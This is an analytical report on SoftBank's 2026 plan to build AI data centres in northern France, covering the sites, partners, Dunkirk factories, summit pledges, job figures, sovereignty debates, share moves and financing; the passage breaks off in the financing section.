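SoftBank did not say who would buy and own the computers. It pledged to "develop and operate" the capacity, which could describe either a landlord that rents out powered buildings or a cloud company that rents out computing. SoftBank has both kinds of business in the United States. In August its subsidiary SB Energy agreed to build and own the Ohio site and lease it to OpenAI for ten years, with Nvidia as the only chip supplier, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called this a "land, power and shell" deal, which suggests that the lease does not cover the chips. In July, SoftBank Group and its telecoms affiliate had set up SB Neo to sell AI cloud services in the United States, a business that normally has to buy or lease its computers. If SoftBank follows the Ohio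 model in France, someone else will have to provide the €129 billion, whereas under the SB Neo model SoftBank and its lenders may have to.

The Ohio project also shows that a figure in gigawatts can refer to either computing capacity or total power. The Department of Energy described the project as a 10-gigawatt data centre with 10 gigawatts of new generation. By August, Axios was reporting 8 gigawatts of computing capacity and 10 gigawatts of generation. If SoftBank's French figure is also for total power, the same ratio would leave 4 gigawatts for computing, at almost €19 billion a gigawatt.

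SoftBank has not published how the €45 billion is split between the three sites. Dividing it in proportion to power would give Le Bosquel about €14.5 billion, Bouchain €5.8 billion and Dunkirk nearly €25 billion, but real costs will depend on each site's ground, grid connection and buildings. SoftBank called the Dunkirk factories a "key industrial pillar" of its French programme but did not say whether the €45 billion includes their cost.

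SoftBank gave no date for starting construction at any of the sites. Macron said on 1 June that work would begin within months and aim to finish between the end of 2029 and the middle of 2030, and that the sites should be in full production by the end of 2030. This agrees with SoftBank's "by 2031" if the phrase means before 2031 begins. TechRepublic's *SoftBank Plans €75B AI Data Center Buildout in France* (2026) took it to mean that the first phase would not arrive until 2031, later than Macron's target. TechRepublic also noted that SoftBank had disclosed no prices or terms of access for customers.

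### The figures since May

SoftBank kept the total at 5 gigawatts when it reported its results on 6 August. Yoshimitsu Goto, the chief financial officer, called the French plan a highlight of the quarter and spoke of "plans" to develop the capacity, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q1 2026 Softbank Corp Earnings Call*.

On 10 November, Eastmoney's *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), a one-sentence news item, reported that a 1.3-gigawatt SoftBank project in France had obtained fast-track status, without naming the site. The figure does not match the 400 megawatts at Bouchain, the 1 gigawatt at Le Bosquel, or the 1.7 gigawatts left for Dunkirk. It could be one part of the Dunkirk project, or the grid power for a site with 1 gigawatt of computers, since Epoch AI's usual ratio of grid power to computer power is 1.3.

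## The three northern sites, the factory and the partners

SoftBank disclosed the most about Le Bosquel and Bouchain, which together make up less than half of the first phase. Loon-Plage, near Dunkirk, makes up the rest, but the company published little about it beyond the name of the town. The table shows what SoftBank and its partners had disclosed about the three data centres by early June 2026.

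| | Le Bosquel | Bouchain | Loon-Plage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Somme | Nord | Nord |
| Capacity | 1 GW | 400 MW | About 1.7 GW, by subtraction |
| Land | Local authority's business park | EDF power-station site | Not stated |
| Route to selection | Call by the local authority | Call by EDF | Not stated |
| Partner | Sesterce | EDF, as landlord | None named |
| Legal form | Joint venture, SoftBank majority | Construction lease, unsigned | Not stated |
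| Permanent jobs | 400 | Not stated | Not stated |

### Le Bosquel and its first developer

The Le Bosquel data centre is planned for a business park beside a toll exit on the A16 motorway. The Communauté de communes Somme Sud-Ouest (CC2SO), the federation of local communes, had been preparing the park for some time. In May 2025 CC2SO advertised for archaeologists to excavate the zone, in BOAMP, the official bulletin of public contracts (*Réalisation de fouilles archéologiques ZAC de le Bosquel*, 2025). The four-month dig was due to start in September. The French state can require excavations before building starts, so CC2SO was dealing with one possible cause of delay a year before SoftBank announced its plan.

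Fluidstack, a London-founded company that rents out computing power for AI, took on the Le Bosquel site before SoftBank. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it announced a memorandum of understanding with the French government to build a one-gigawatt AI supercomputer, with an initial investment of €10 billion. Two French ministers signed the memorandum, and World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* reported that the company had already secured strong interest from its financial partners. The local authorities selected Fluidstack's project for Le Bosquel.

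Thirteen months after the summit, Fluidstack pulled out. TheEnergyMag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report of 18 March, attributes the decision to larger contracts in the United States, including a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for Anthropic in New York and Texas. Fluidstack also withdrew from a second French project with Mistral and the developer Eclairion, south of Paris. By November it had started building a 99-acre campus in Virginia, according to the entry *Fluidstack* in Baxtel's trade directory.

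Fluidstack left France once American customers offered more, even though it had ministers' signatures, a place in Macron's €109 billion programme and a site with priority access to the grid. SoftBank could face the same choice, since it is developing a much larger site in Ohio. But SoftBank is a far bigger company than Fluidstack, and Son presented the French plan in person beside the president, so leaving would probably damage its reputation more.

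The withdrawal also helps explain how SoftBank found a gigawatt site so quickly. Bloomberg reported the withdrawal about two weeks before Macron met Son in Tokyo. By then the authorities had reopened Le Bosquel to bidders but had not yet chosen a replacement. The joint venture between SoftBank and Sesterce had won the site by 30 May, at most ten and a half weeks after the report.

The search for a new developer may have begun earlier. In January, the Ministère de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique counted two fast-track sites that still had no developer. One was probably Dunkirk, because the port was about to invite bids. The other may have been Montereau, where EDF and OpCore were still negotiating, or Le Bosquel, which would mean that officials already doubted Fluidstack.

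In the release announcing the joint venture, the prefect of the Somme, Rollon Mouchel-Blaisot, said government services had provided "rigorous and independent expertise" throughout CC2SO's call. SoftBank did not name the other candidates or say how CC2SO had scored them.

The site covers 33 hectares, and RTE could supply up to 1.4 gigawatts, according to Baxtel. That is 40 per cent more than the 1 gigawatt SoftBank announced. The extra power would comfortably cover cooling and other overheads if SoftBank's figure includes only the power for the computers. But the margin is weak evidence that it does, because developers often reserve more power than they plan to use, and Fluidstack had also planned 1 gigawatt for the same land.

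CC2SO had told prospective operators to expect 240 megawatts within two years, according to Baxtel's *Bosquel Business Park (Hauts-de-France)*. A developer could therefore open the first buildings and start earning rent while RTE was still working on the full connection. If that timetable still holds, Le Bosquel would initially have nearly as much power as France's most powerful data centre had in the summer of 2025.

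### What SoftBank promised around Le Bosquel

SoftBank said the campus, once running, would create 400 long-term skilled jobs in operations, energy systems, security, maintenance and infrastructure management. It gave no figure for construction jobs, saying only that the work would involve a wide range of companies and contractors.

The joint venture also plans a €10 million endowment fund to help local companies, community groups and places of education adopt AI. It will run the fund together with the regional government of Hauts-de-France. The fund is worth less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of Le Bosquel, which would be about €14.5 billion if cost is proportional to power. SoftBank did not specify whether it intended to preserve the fund's capital or spend it. Preserving the capital and earning 4 per cent a year on it would provide €400,000 a year for grants, while spending it would allow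 larger grants for a shorter time.

The architects, Patriarche, have planned a community centre on the campus where residents, businesses and students can meet. Alain Desfosses, the president of CC2SO, said the project had to benefit local residents as well as France's digital future, and cited the fund and the community centre as evidence that it would. SoftBank also promised to minimise water use but set no limit. The number of jobs and the size of the fund are the only promises at Le Bosquel with figures that anyone could check later.

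### Sesterce, the partner at Le Bosquel

Sesterce is a French AI infrastructure company founded in 2018 by Youssef El Manssouri, its chief executive, and Anthony Tchakerian, its general manager. It describes itself as a developer and operator of "high density AI factories" that supplies computing to businesses, AI model developers, and large cloud providers. The description in SoftBank's release includes no completed campus and no figure for Sesterce's current capacity, so it provides little evidence of whether the company can build at this scale.

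SoftBank owns the majority of the joint venture, but the companies have not published the exact split or how much money each will contribute. SoftBank said it would bring a global infrastructure platform and Sesterce would bring "data center capabilities". A local partner may also have helped SoftBank enter a French selection procedure at short notice.

SoftBank left open who will supply the computers for the whole French plan, and Sesterce might buy or operate some of them. Its business includes clusters of graphics processors as well as buildings. El Manssouri and Tchakerian said Le Bosquel could become an "AI Factory" combining energy, computing and execution, and the prefect spoke of a world-class supercomputer. These descriptions fit a company that sells computing better than one that rents out powered halls. But Sesterce's partnership with SoftBank doesn't prove that it will supply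 any machines, and the cost of equipping a full gigawatt would be enormous for such a young company.

In October 2026 Sesterce announced another large project, at a former paper mill in Jämsä, Finland. Telecompaper's *Sesterce to invest up to EUR 10 bln in AI campus* describes a first phase of 200 megawatts, which could grow to 600, and reports that Sesterce eventually aims for more than 1 gigawatt across several old industrial sites in Finland. The headline gives the investment as "up to" €10 billion, but the article gives it as more than €10 billion.

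If €10 billion pays for all 600 megawatts in Jämsä, the cost is about €16.7 billion a gigawatt. That is slightly above SoftBank's average in France and consistent with a price that excludes the computers. If it pays for only the first 200 megawatts, the cost is €50 billion a gigawatt, which would easily be enough to include the computers.

Sesterce said it already had an anchor customer for the Finnish campus, meaning a large client whose long contract helps a developer to borrow. It had announced none for Le Bosquel when it formed the joint venture with SoftBank. The Finnish contract suggests that a buyer of computing considers Sesterce credible. But Sesterce will have to staff and finance two projects of similar size over the same years, and the Finnish one already has a customer. SoftBank's majority stake gives the French campus some protection if Sesterce puts Finland first.

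### Bouchain and EDF's lease

Bouchain is near Valenciennes, in the Nord. EDF's 250-megawatt coal plant there closed in 2015, according to BeBeez's *EDF selects SoftBank and Eclairion to deliver AI data center projects* (2026), a reprinted Data Center Dynamics article. A 585-megawatt gas plant on the same site still runs. EDF cited low-carbon electricity when promoting the data centre and did not propose to supply it from the gas plant. SoftBank's data centre would draw power from the national grid, as most large French users do.

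EDF named SoftBank "Preferred Bidder No. 1" after a call for expressions of interest. It judged the projects on their technical, legal and financial soundness, their fit with the site and its environmental requirements, and how well they would integrate into the area. Going by the "No. 1", EDF appears to have ranked the candidates and may have kept another in reserve, though it named no runner-up.

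SoftBank will not own the land. Under the construction lease (*bail à construction*) that EDF is offering, SoftBank would have to maintain the buildings it puts up. The lease must run for 18 to 99 years. The tenant can mortgage its rights under the lease, so a bank can lend against the project. When the lease ends, the buildings pass to the landowner unless the contract provides otherwise.

EDF uses the same arrangement at Loire-sur-Rhône, south of Lyon. Its *Procédure de demande d'accès aux documents de l'Appel à Manifestation d'Intérêt* (2025), the entry instructions for a similar call there, specifies a promise of a construction lease followed by the lease itself, and rules out a sale. The promise normally reserves the land for the developer while it carries out studies and applies for permits, and sets the conditions that the parties must meet before the lease takes effect. The developer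 avoids committing to decades of rent on a site where it may never be allowed to build, and the landowner can look for another developer if the conditions are not met in time.

EDF and SoftBank had not signed either document when EDF announced its choice, and neither company had announced a signing by early December 2026. They may have signed the preliminary lease privately, since EDF expected to sign it during SoftBank's studies.

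EDF did not say when SoftBank entered the competition for Bouchain, a date that would help show when the company became interested in France. At Loire-sur-Rhône, candidates had to request the documents by 19 January 2026, more than two months before Macron met Son, and EDF announced its choice there at about the same time as at Bouchain. If the Bouchain call followed a similar calendar, either SoftBank was already considering French sites before Macron's invitation or EDF let it in late. Either would complicate the account that Macron and Son gave at the Élysée. But EDF may equally have run Bouchain to a later timetable, which would be consistent with their account.

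EDF chose Eclairion for a data centre of about 330 megawatts at Loire-sur-Rhône. Eclairion was founded only in 2024, but it is already developing a site outside Paris for Mistral's computers. Like SoftBank, which EDF also selected, Eclairion must complete its studies before taking on a lease.

A data centre could bring EDF decades of rent and a large electricity customer. In a later call, at Creys-Mépieu in south-eastern France, EDF (2026) offers developers electricity contracts adapted to their needs and help from design to opening. It has not announced an electricity contract with SoftBank for Bouchain. Neither company published a jobs figure for the site or announced a local fund like the one at Le Bosquel, although EDF said it wanted projects that created long-term value for local communities.

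### Loon-Plage and the port's other data centre

Loon-Plage is a town just west of Dunkirk, and much of the western half of Dunkirk's port lies on its territory. SoftBank named it as the location of the Dunkirk data centre but did not publish the site's capacity. Subtracting the other sites' capacities from the first-phase total leaves 1.7 gigawatts for Loon-Plage, or 55 per cent of that total.

Le Bosquel, which has a grid limit of 1.4 gigawatts, matches the 1.3-gigawatt project that Eastmoney reported in November at least as well as Loon-Plage does. The best way to estimate Loon-Plage's size is still to subtract the other two sites' capacity from the total SoftBank announced, though SoftBank could shift capacity between the three sites and still deliver that total.

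SoftBank did not disclose the site's area. Le Bosquel would have about 30 megawatts per hectare and the Fouju campus 20. At those densities, 1.7 gigawatts would need between 56 and 85 hectares. A port with large industrial zones could plausibly have that much land, but the May announcement does not identify the plot or its owner.

The port authority is running a tender for another data centre, separate from SoftBank's. Its tender document, Grand Port Maritime de Dunkerque's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2026), covers about 21 hectares south of the Western Harbour, in the communes of Saint-Georges-sur-l'Aa, Bourbourg and Craywick. RTE could supply up to 700 megawatts there. Bids were due on 15 May. Two weeks later, in SoftBank's announcement, the heads of the port and the urban community described a Western Harbour tender as still under way.

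The port's plot lies outside Loon-Plage and has less than half the power that SoftBank's data centre would need. The port did not name the candidates, so SoftBank may have bid for the plot too, but any project there would be in addition to the one at Loon-Plage.

The difference matters for the claim that the state had prepared SoftBank's sites in advance. The port of Dunkirk's entry on the government's fast-track list almost certainly refers to the tender plot. The port had requested priority status for that plot, and the state granted it on 15 December 2025. Le Bosquel had its own entry on the list. Loon-Plage, SoftBank's largest site, may not have received the same priority.

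The tender also gives some idea of the terms a developer can expect from the port. The winner first receives a promise of a construction lease, as at Bouchain, and must pay for all works on its land, including roads and the substation that lowers the voltage. Candidates must explain how they will reuse waste heat, which the Dunkirk area hopes to pipe to homes and factories. The port excludes projects mainly for storage or backup. It also tells bidders that another company has reserved ten neighbouring hectares for an electrical converter station, which needs approval from the French and British energy regulators.

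No such details are public for Loon-Plage. The heads of the port and the urban community welcomed SoftBank's project without mentioning a call for bids for its site. If the port owns the land, it may have used a different procedure or may still have to run one. SoftBank announced no data-centre partner, permanent jobs figure or endowment fund for Loon-Plage, which is supposed to provide more than half of the first phase.

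### The two factories at Dunkirk

SoftBank Group will run one of the two factories at the port, which will make enclosures, and Schneider Electric will run the other, which will integrate power modules. Lescure, the economy minister, called the Schneider Electric project a "robotized plant", and SoftBank said the cluster would use its own robotics and automation.

A power module is a section of a data centre's electrical system that a factory assembles in advance. Electricity reaches a very large site at a high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage in stages to a level the computers can use, switchgear directs the electricity and cuts it off when there is a fault, and batteries keep the computers running through brief interruptions. Conventionally, electricians install and connect much of this equipment in rooms inside the building. With prefabrication, factory workers mount, wire and test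 it on a frame or in a container-sized housing, and workers on site then install the module and connect it at each end. "Integrate" in SoftBank's announcement means this assembly work, for which Schneider Electric can use its own components and those of local suppliers.

SoftBank did not explain what it meant by enclosures. In a data centre the word can refer to the metal cabinets that hold the computers or to the larger housings around electrical equipment. Putting the two factories in one cluster would make most sense if SoftBank built the housings and Schneider Electric filled them, but SoftBank might make cabinets instead, or both. At 40 kilowatts per cabinet, roughly the lower end for AI machines in EY's survey, 3.1 gigawatts of computers would fill 77,500 cabinets, or fewer if the machines were denser.

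Prefabrication saves time mainly because two stages of work can happen at once. A conventional builder has to finish a room before electricians can equip it, whereas a factory can assemble the equipment while other workers are still laying foundations. Repeating one design also makes the work faster and more predictable, and engineers can find faults while a module is still in the factory, where they are easier to fix. The builder needs fewer specialist electricians on site, which helps a company that wants to build three large data centres in the same region within a few years. Olivier Blum, Schneider Electric's chief executive, called the modules "a key lever" for combining speed with scale.

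If each module handled 2 megawatts, the first phase would need 1,550 of them, not counting spares. A production line beside the largest site could make hundreds of similar units in succession and send them a short distance to Loon-Plage or by road to the other two sites.

The factory cannot speed up permits or the construction of power lines to the sites, and SoftBank still has to build it. On Macron's timetable, construction of the data centres would start within months, so if the factory took two years to open, it would be too late to supply the first buildings. SoftBank would then have to buy modules for those buildings from existing plants. This would be manageable, since Schneider Electric already makes prefabricated power modules, but the Dunkirk factory would supply less of the first phase.

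SoftBank did not publish an investment figure, headcount or opening date for either factory. It expected the whole French investment to create "thousands of high-skilled jobs" across construction, engineering, operations, robotics and manufacturing. At Le Bosquel's rate of 400 permanent jobs per gigawatt, the first-phase data centres would employ about 1,240 people and the full 5 gigawatts about 2,000. Most jobs beyond that would have to come from the factories and construction sites, and a highly automated factory may employ fewer people than its output suggests.

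Both factories would be in an area that is already trying to attract heavy industry. The port's tender document lists the battery makers Verkor and ProLogium among companies that are building or considering large plants in Dunkirk. The area gives SoftBank and Schneider Electric suppliers and a local authority used to big projects, but the two companies may have to compete with other manufacturers for technicians. SoftBank plans partnerships with universities, engineering schools and training institutions in the region, but did not name any in May.

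The factories could stay in use after the building programme ends if they also supply other customers. SoftBank and Schneider Electric may intend to sell to other developers, since they said they wanted a stronger supply chain for France and Europe. Without other customers, a factory sized to equip 3.1 gigawatts in a few years would have much less work after the first phase, unless SoftBank went ahead with the remaining 1.9 gigawatts.

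### SB Energy and the sites still to come

SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary building the Ohio data centre, appears once in the French announcement. SoftBank said it would work with SB Energy "and other strategic partners" to develop the projects, but did not assign any of them a specific task.

The Ohio site needs its own power station, but in France the grid would supply the electricity, so SoftBank would rely less on SB Energy's experience in power generation and more on its experience in designing, building and leasing data centres. At Le Bosquel, SB Energy would also have to share the work with Sesterce, whose stated skills overlap with its own. EDF named SoftBank Group as its preferred bidder at Bouchain, but a subsidiary could still sign the lease, as is common for large property projects. Lenders will care which company signs, because a lease signed by a small project company is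 worth less to them without a guarantee from its parent.

SoftBank named no sites in May for the remaining 1.9 gigawatts, which would require two campuses the size of Le Bosquel or five the size of Bouchain. More than half of the government's suitable sites had no developer at the end of January, although those still free may be smaller or harder to connect.

EDF is offering more land for data centres. On 3 July 2026, five weeks after SoftBank's announcement, it opened the call at Creys-Mépieu, again for a construction lease. In November it was setting up a unit to make money from its unused land, starting with former fossil-fuel power stations, according to La Lettre's *France's EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* (2026). EDF has not linked either step to SoftBank, which would have to compete for Creys-Mépieu like any other developer.

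## June 2026: the Choose France and G7 summits, and the dispute over jobs and sovereignty

On the morning of 1 June 2026, two days after SoftBank announced its plan, Macron and Son presented it together at the Élysée. Son and the chief executive of Schneider Electric signed agreements there while Macron looked on, according to Euronews (2026). Macron then went to Versailles for the ninth Choose France summit, which more than 200 heads of foreign companies attended. France would host the G7 leaders from 15 to 17 June.

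The government announced 71 projects at Versailles, worth €93 billion and expected to create more than 15,600 jobs. Choose France's press kit, *Dossier de presse* (2026), lists 231 announcements worth €87 billion from the eight earlier summits. Macron said on 1 June that the €87 billion had been "confirmés, délivrés" (confirmed, delivered). That is hard to believe, since companies had announced €40.8 billion of it only a year before, and the press kit describes the whole sum as announcements.

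Macron called the new €93 billion "confirmed" too, and staked his "credibility" on companies carrying out the projects, according to AFP's *Macron announces 93 bn euros in 'Choose France' foreign investments* (2026). Some pledges were still conditional. The British energy company Octopus would build a heat-pump factory only once enough customers were installing the pumps, and the Emirati fund MGX had yet to choose the site for its second data-centre campus.

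### What the €93 billion includes

Macron said at the Élysée that the official total counts only the €45 billion of SoftBank's first phase, and the amounts in the press kit confirm this. The table adds up these amounts, using the upper figure where a company gave a range.

| Pledge | € billion |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, first phase | 45 |
| Brookfield, increase on its 2025 pledge | 10 |
| Nebius | 8 |
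| MGX and Bpifrance, second campus | 7.5 |
| Verne and Ardian | 5 |
| Phoenix Group | 4 |
| All other projects | about 13.6 |
| **Total** | **about 93** |
| SoftBank, remaining programme (not counted) | up to 30 |

If the government had counted SoftBank's full €75 billion, the total would have been about €123 billion. Chang reported a rival count of more than €110 billion, which appears to include the full €75 billion but covers only AI and data centres. It therefore leaves out the steelworks, medicines and warehouses in the official total, and adds €30 billion for SoftBank sites that nobody has named.

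Chang also reports that the pledges would add about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, which is roughly the sum of SoftBank's 5 gigawatts, MGX's 3 and the smaller projects. But MGX's figure includes the 1.4 gigawatts at Fouju that its consortium announced in 2025, so the new capacity is closer to 8.5 gigawatts.

SoftBank's pledge accounts for 48 per cent of the official total. Without it, the summit would have raised €48 billion, still more than the 2025 record. The six AI infrastructure pledges make up 85 per cent of the total, which leaves less than €14 billion for all other industries combined.

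### The G7 two weeks later

Macron wanted to use the G7 to present France as Europe's AI power, running on nuclear electricity. SoftBank's plan provided the largest figure in that pitch, Stanciuc (2026) wrote on the opening day in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*. She also cited Bloomberg's objection that the pitch rested largely on money and infrastructure that Macron did not control. Macron had already claimed, beside Son on 1 June, that the projects would make France by far the leading host of data centres in Europe.

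The plan predated the G7 summit, contrary to accounts that treat the investment as a result of it. The summit did not enlarge the plan, and SoftBank was still describing 5 gigawatts when it reported its results in August. The summit could not have supplied much of what the project lacked, because French authorities issue building permits and the loans and customers have to come from companies. Macron gained an example to show other leaders, and SoftBank gained some publicity.

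### How many jobs

SoftBank promised "thousands of high-skilled jobs" in France but gave a number only for Le Bosquel, where it expects 400 permanent posts. The government's press kit has figures for the whole first phase.

| Work | Jobs | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Building the data centres | about 8,600 | Until mid-2030 at the latest, on Macron's timetable |
| Running the data centres | 900 | Permanent |
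| Dunkirk factories | 350 | As long as there are orders |

Nearly nine in ten of these jobs are in construction. The press kit does not specify whether 8,600 is the peak number of workers on site or the total who will work there over time, which could be much larger. Some of the construction workers will be highly skilled, and a region with high unemployment would welcome four years of work. But SoftBank can reach "thousands" only by counting them. Even if it built all 5 gigawatts and staffed the later sites at the same rate, it would have about 1,800 other workers, with 1,450 running data centres and 350 in the factories.

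The 900 operating jobs are also fewer than Le Bosquel's staffing would suggest. If that campus employs 400 people, Bouchain and Loon-Plage will share the other 500, although they have twice its capacity. The press kit gives the 350 factory jobs as the total for the whole industrial cluster in one place and for Schneider Electric's plant alone in another.

The government's total of 15,600 jobs appears to exclude construction work. The permanent jobs listed for individual projects add up to a little over 15,000, and adding SoftBank's 8,600 builders would take the total far above 15,600. If only permanent jobs are counted, SoftBank accounts for almost half the money and 8 per cent of the jobs. Amazon, the logistics company GXO and the warehouse developer VGP promise about 9,000 jobs between them, well over half the total. Amazon and VGP are spending about €2 billion, and GXO's entry gives no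 amount.

Critics had made the same point about the whole industry. *Data centers* (Montor, 2026) reports that Trendeo, which tracks investment and job announcements in France, counted €67 billion of investment in French data centres in 2025 and 2,800 jobs, or about €24 million per job. SoftBank's first phase costs €50 million per operating job, or €36 million including the factory jobs.

Trendeo must have been counting planned projects, because €67 billion would have paid for several times the commercial data-centre capacity that France had in 2025. Companies often publish a project's cost before its headcount, so Trendeo's jobs figure may be too low. A count based on SoftBank's statements of 30 May, for example, would have included 400 permanent jobs, less than half the number the government gave two days later. The 2025 projects may therefore create somewhat more jobs per euro than Trendeo's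 figures suggest, but they would have to create many times more to be comparable to an ordinary factory.

Loup Cellard, a sociologist at the computer science laboratory LISN, objects to how operators count jobs. He told Montor that they combine their own staff with contractors and with construction workers, who far outnumber the people who later run the site. He cites Data4's 133-hectare campus at Marcoussis, south of Paris, where the company says 1,100 people work. Data4 itself employs only 165 of them, or about eight for each of the 20 buildings. He says a logistics company would employ 300 to 400 people on a comparable area.

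Cellard is right that a reader should know who employs these people, but the other 935 at Marcoussis also have jobs, and including them gives 55 people per building. The more serious problem is that SoftBank's figure of "thousands" combines temporary construction jobs with permanent ones, unlike the government's table of projects.

The industry replies with a forecast by the trade body France Datacenter and EY of 50,000 direct jobs in French data centres by 2030, more than 90 per cent of them on permanent contracts. This is difficult to reconcile with the industry's other numbers. Montor reports industry estimates of about 11,300 existing posts and 28,000 more by the end of the decade, or about 39,300 in total. EY's own survey puts direct jobs at 30,000 in 2024. These sources probably define the industry differently.

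They also disagree about jobs elsewhere in the economy. The industry says that each direct job can support 1.5 others, for example at suppliers. EY's figures for 2024, based on data from the national statistics office, put the number at 0.61. SoftBank's 900 operating jobs would therefore support about 1,350 further jobs at the industry's ratio, or about 550 at EY's.

A better argument for the industry is that cost per job is the wrong test, because SoftBank and its lenders are supposed to provide the €45 billion and would not otherwise spend it on a French car factory. France contributes mostly land and electricity. SoftBank compares fairly well on land, with about 12 permanent jobs per hectare at Le Bosquel against the 20 that VGP expects on its sites, but badly on electricity. The first phase could use up to 27 TWh a year, nearly 30 per cent of France's record surplus in 2025, to employ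 900 people. That does France little harm while it has power to spare, but rather more if other employers later want the same electricity.

Jobs were a sensitive subject at the time of the summit. Rose and Bridge noted that French unemployment had recently risen above 8 per cent. Three days after the summit, Franceinfo's *Cela ne fait pas une dynamique industrielle* (2026; roughly, "that doesn't amount to industrial momentum") reviewed the pledges made since 2018 and concluded that their effect on the economy, and especially on jobs, was more limited than the totals implied. A figure in the government's own press kit supports that conclusion. Factory openings and major extensions exceeded closures and major cuts by 19 in 2025, down from 88 in 2024, while the sums pledged at Choose France more than doubled.

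### What control a French site gives

Economy minister Roland Lescure said that SoftBank's investment "contributes to our goal of digital sovereignty" (Katanich, *Creating thousands of high-skilled jobs*, 2026). SoftBank likewise said that Le Bosquel would support "technological sovereignty" in France and Europe. Macron mostly argued for speed. He wanted Europe to catch up in computing capacity, and said that Europe and Japan had to move fast because the United States and China were doing so (The Star, *France gets US$108bil in investment pledges*, 2026).

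At the Élysée, Macron also said the plan would turn French energy into AI capacity "pour le monde entier" (for the whole world). That describes an export business, possibly a good one, but a country can export a lot of computing and still depend on foreigners for the computing it uses.

*Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026), an article published in November by the environmental news site Bon Pote, mainly criticises politicians for using the word sovereignty to mean several different things. Julien Nocetti, a researcher at the French foreign policy institute IFRI, told Kloetzli that sovereignty means keeping control of one's own dependencies, above all the most critical ones, rather than being self-sufficient. By that definition, a data centre's location settles only some of the questions about sovereignty.

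A data centre built in France is subject to French law. French authorities decide whether SoftBank may build and under what environmental conditions, and they can inspect and tax what it builds. French courts can enforce their judgments against the property. RTE controls the connection to the grid, so a foreign government cannot cut off the electricity by ordering one of its own utilities to do so. At Bouchain, state-owned EDF would also still own the land.

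Building the data centres in France does not restrict who can use them. SoftBank intends to serve AI companies, cloud providers, businesses, public institutions and research organisations, and it has not set aside a share of capacity for French or European customers. An American AI company could rent all 3.1 gigawatts, a realistic possibility given that SoftBank's largest AI investment is in OpenAI.

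Foreign tenants also remain subject to their own countries' laws. American courts can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in France. SoftBank is Japanese, so whether American courts could demand data held in its centres would depend on who operates the computers and who rents them.

The chips are another dependency. American companies design most of the processors used in AI data centres, and the US government can restrict their export. If that happened, chips already installed at Dunkirk would keep working. But operators replace this equipment every few years, so France's computing capacity there would slowly become obsolete.

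Kloetzli reports that in the summer of 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to temporarily cut off foreigners' access to its most powerful models. French users would have lost access even if the models had been running in Hauts-de-France, so a data centre's location may matter little for sovereignty.

The ministers' case is strongest in an emergency of this kind. A French company such as Mistral could run its own models on machines in Dunkirk if it had a contract for them or the state found a lawful way to give it priority. France would not have this option if the machines were in Ohio. The option is much less useful without an agreement with SoftBank that guarantees French users access in a crisis, and the government has not published one.

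The critics' strongest figure concerns ownership. Non-European companies hold more than 90 per cent of the electrical power reserved for data-centre projects in France, according to the inquiry's report, which Kloetzli cites. She also cites a European Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will operate 65 per cent of Europe's data centres by 2028. SoftBank's investment would make France less dependent on those three companies, but SoftBank is not European either, although its French partner Sesterce has a minority share at Le Bosquel.

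The Dunkirk factories would bring 350 jobs and may do more for French industry than the data centres. Schneider Electric, a French company, would make equipment there that every large data centre needs. A strong position in power equipment gives a country leverage when it buys chips, which is a modest kind of sovereignty.

### How the parties responded

French politicians agreed that dependence on American technology was a problem but disagreed about whether foreign-owned data centres were a solution. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who leads the left-wing party La France insoumise, called for "digital decolonisation" from the United States. Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right Rassemblement national, said AI was already a matter of national sovereignty. Édouard Philippe, a centre-right former prime minister, warned that France and the EU could become vassals. All three remarks, quoted by Kloetzli,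 are about sovereignty in general, not SoftBank.

Opponents on the left asked for a moratorium on "non-sovereign" data centres, the proposal that would affect the plan most directly. Its effect would depend on how "non-sovereign" was defined. If the test were majority ownership by a European company, the moratorium would stop all SoftBank's sites but spare French operators whose machines run on American chips. If the test also covered chips, almost nobody could build. Nocetti thinks that nationalising all of this infrastructure is an illusion, especially as AI spreads and needs ever more computing.

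According to Chang, officials and investors who supported the projects warned after the summit that limited grid capacity and slow permits could cause delays.

### SoftBank's shares in June

SoftBank's shares rose by about 14 per cent in Tokyo on 1 June and closed at a record. This made the company worth ¥48.8 trillion, more than Toyota, which was worth ¥45.9 trillion and had been Japan's most valuable company for 22 years, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Dethrones Toyota as Japan’s Most Valuable Firm* (2026).

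SoftBank overtook Toyota in market value on the first day of trading after it announced the French plan, and AFP's *SoftBank overtakes Toyota as Japan's most valuable company* (2026) links the two events. Xinhua's article of the same title does not mention France and attributes the rise to reports that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. Quartz (2026) gives the most convincing explanation, that the French plan "added fresh momentum" to a rally that had begun in May with news of possible listings by OpenAI and SB Energy. SoftBank's shares had already nearly doubled since January.

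The rise was also probably too large for the French plan to be its main cause. SoftBank gained roughly €32 billion in market value in one day. For the French plan alone to explain that, investors would have had to believe that data centres costing €45 billion, with no announced tenant, would be worth about €77 billion.

On 4 June SoftBank's shares fell by more than 10 per cent in Tokyo (*Softbank*, 2026), enough to cancel most of an earlier 14 per cent rise. They jumped again on 15 June, the opening day of the G7, but Schlegel (2026) attributes this to hopes that the conflict in the Middle East would ease, which lifted Asian technology shares generally.

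## How SoftBank could pay for it: funds, debt and customers to December 2026

SoftBank has disclosed very little about how it will finance the French plan. SoftBank Group announced the size of the investment on 30 May but did not say how much would be its own money and how much it would borrow. By early December 2026 it had not announced a lender or a tenant for any of the three data centres, and the only co-investor it had named was Sesterce, at Le Bosquel.

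"SoftBank does not put all of the money," Son said at the Élysée on 1 June, according to CEOInterviews. He said the company could use project finance because it had "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, as customers, and that it already worked this way in the United States. He put the total cost, including chips and systems, at close to $750 billion, three times as much per gigawatt as his figure for Ohio.

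### How a data centre is usually financed

Project finance is borrowing by a company set up for one project, which repays the loans from that project's income. The developer first creates the company and gives it everything the project needs, such as the land lease, permits, grid connection and building contracts. The developer also pays part of the cost, often around a fifth, in return for shares. This money is called equity. The developer can sell some of the shares to pension funds or infrastructure funds, which favour steady rental income.

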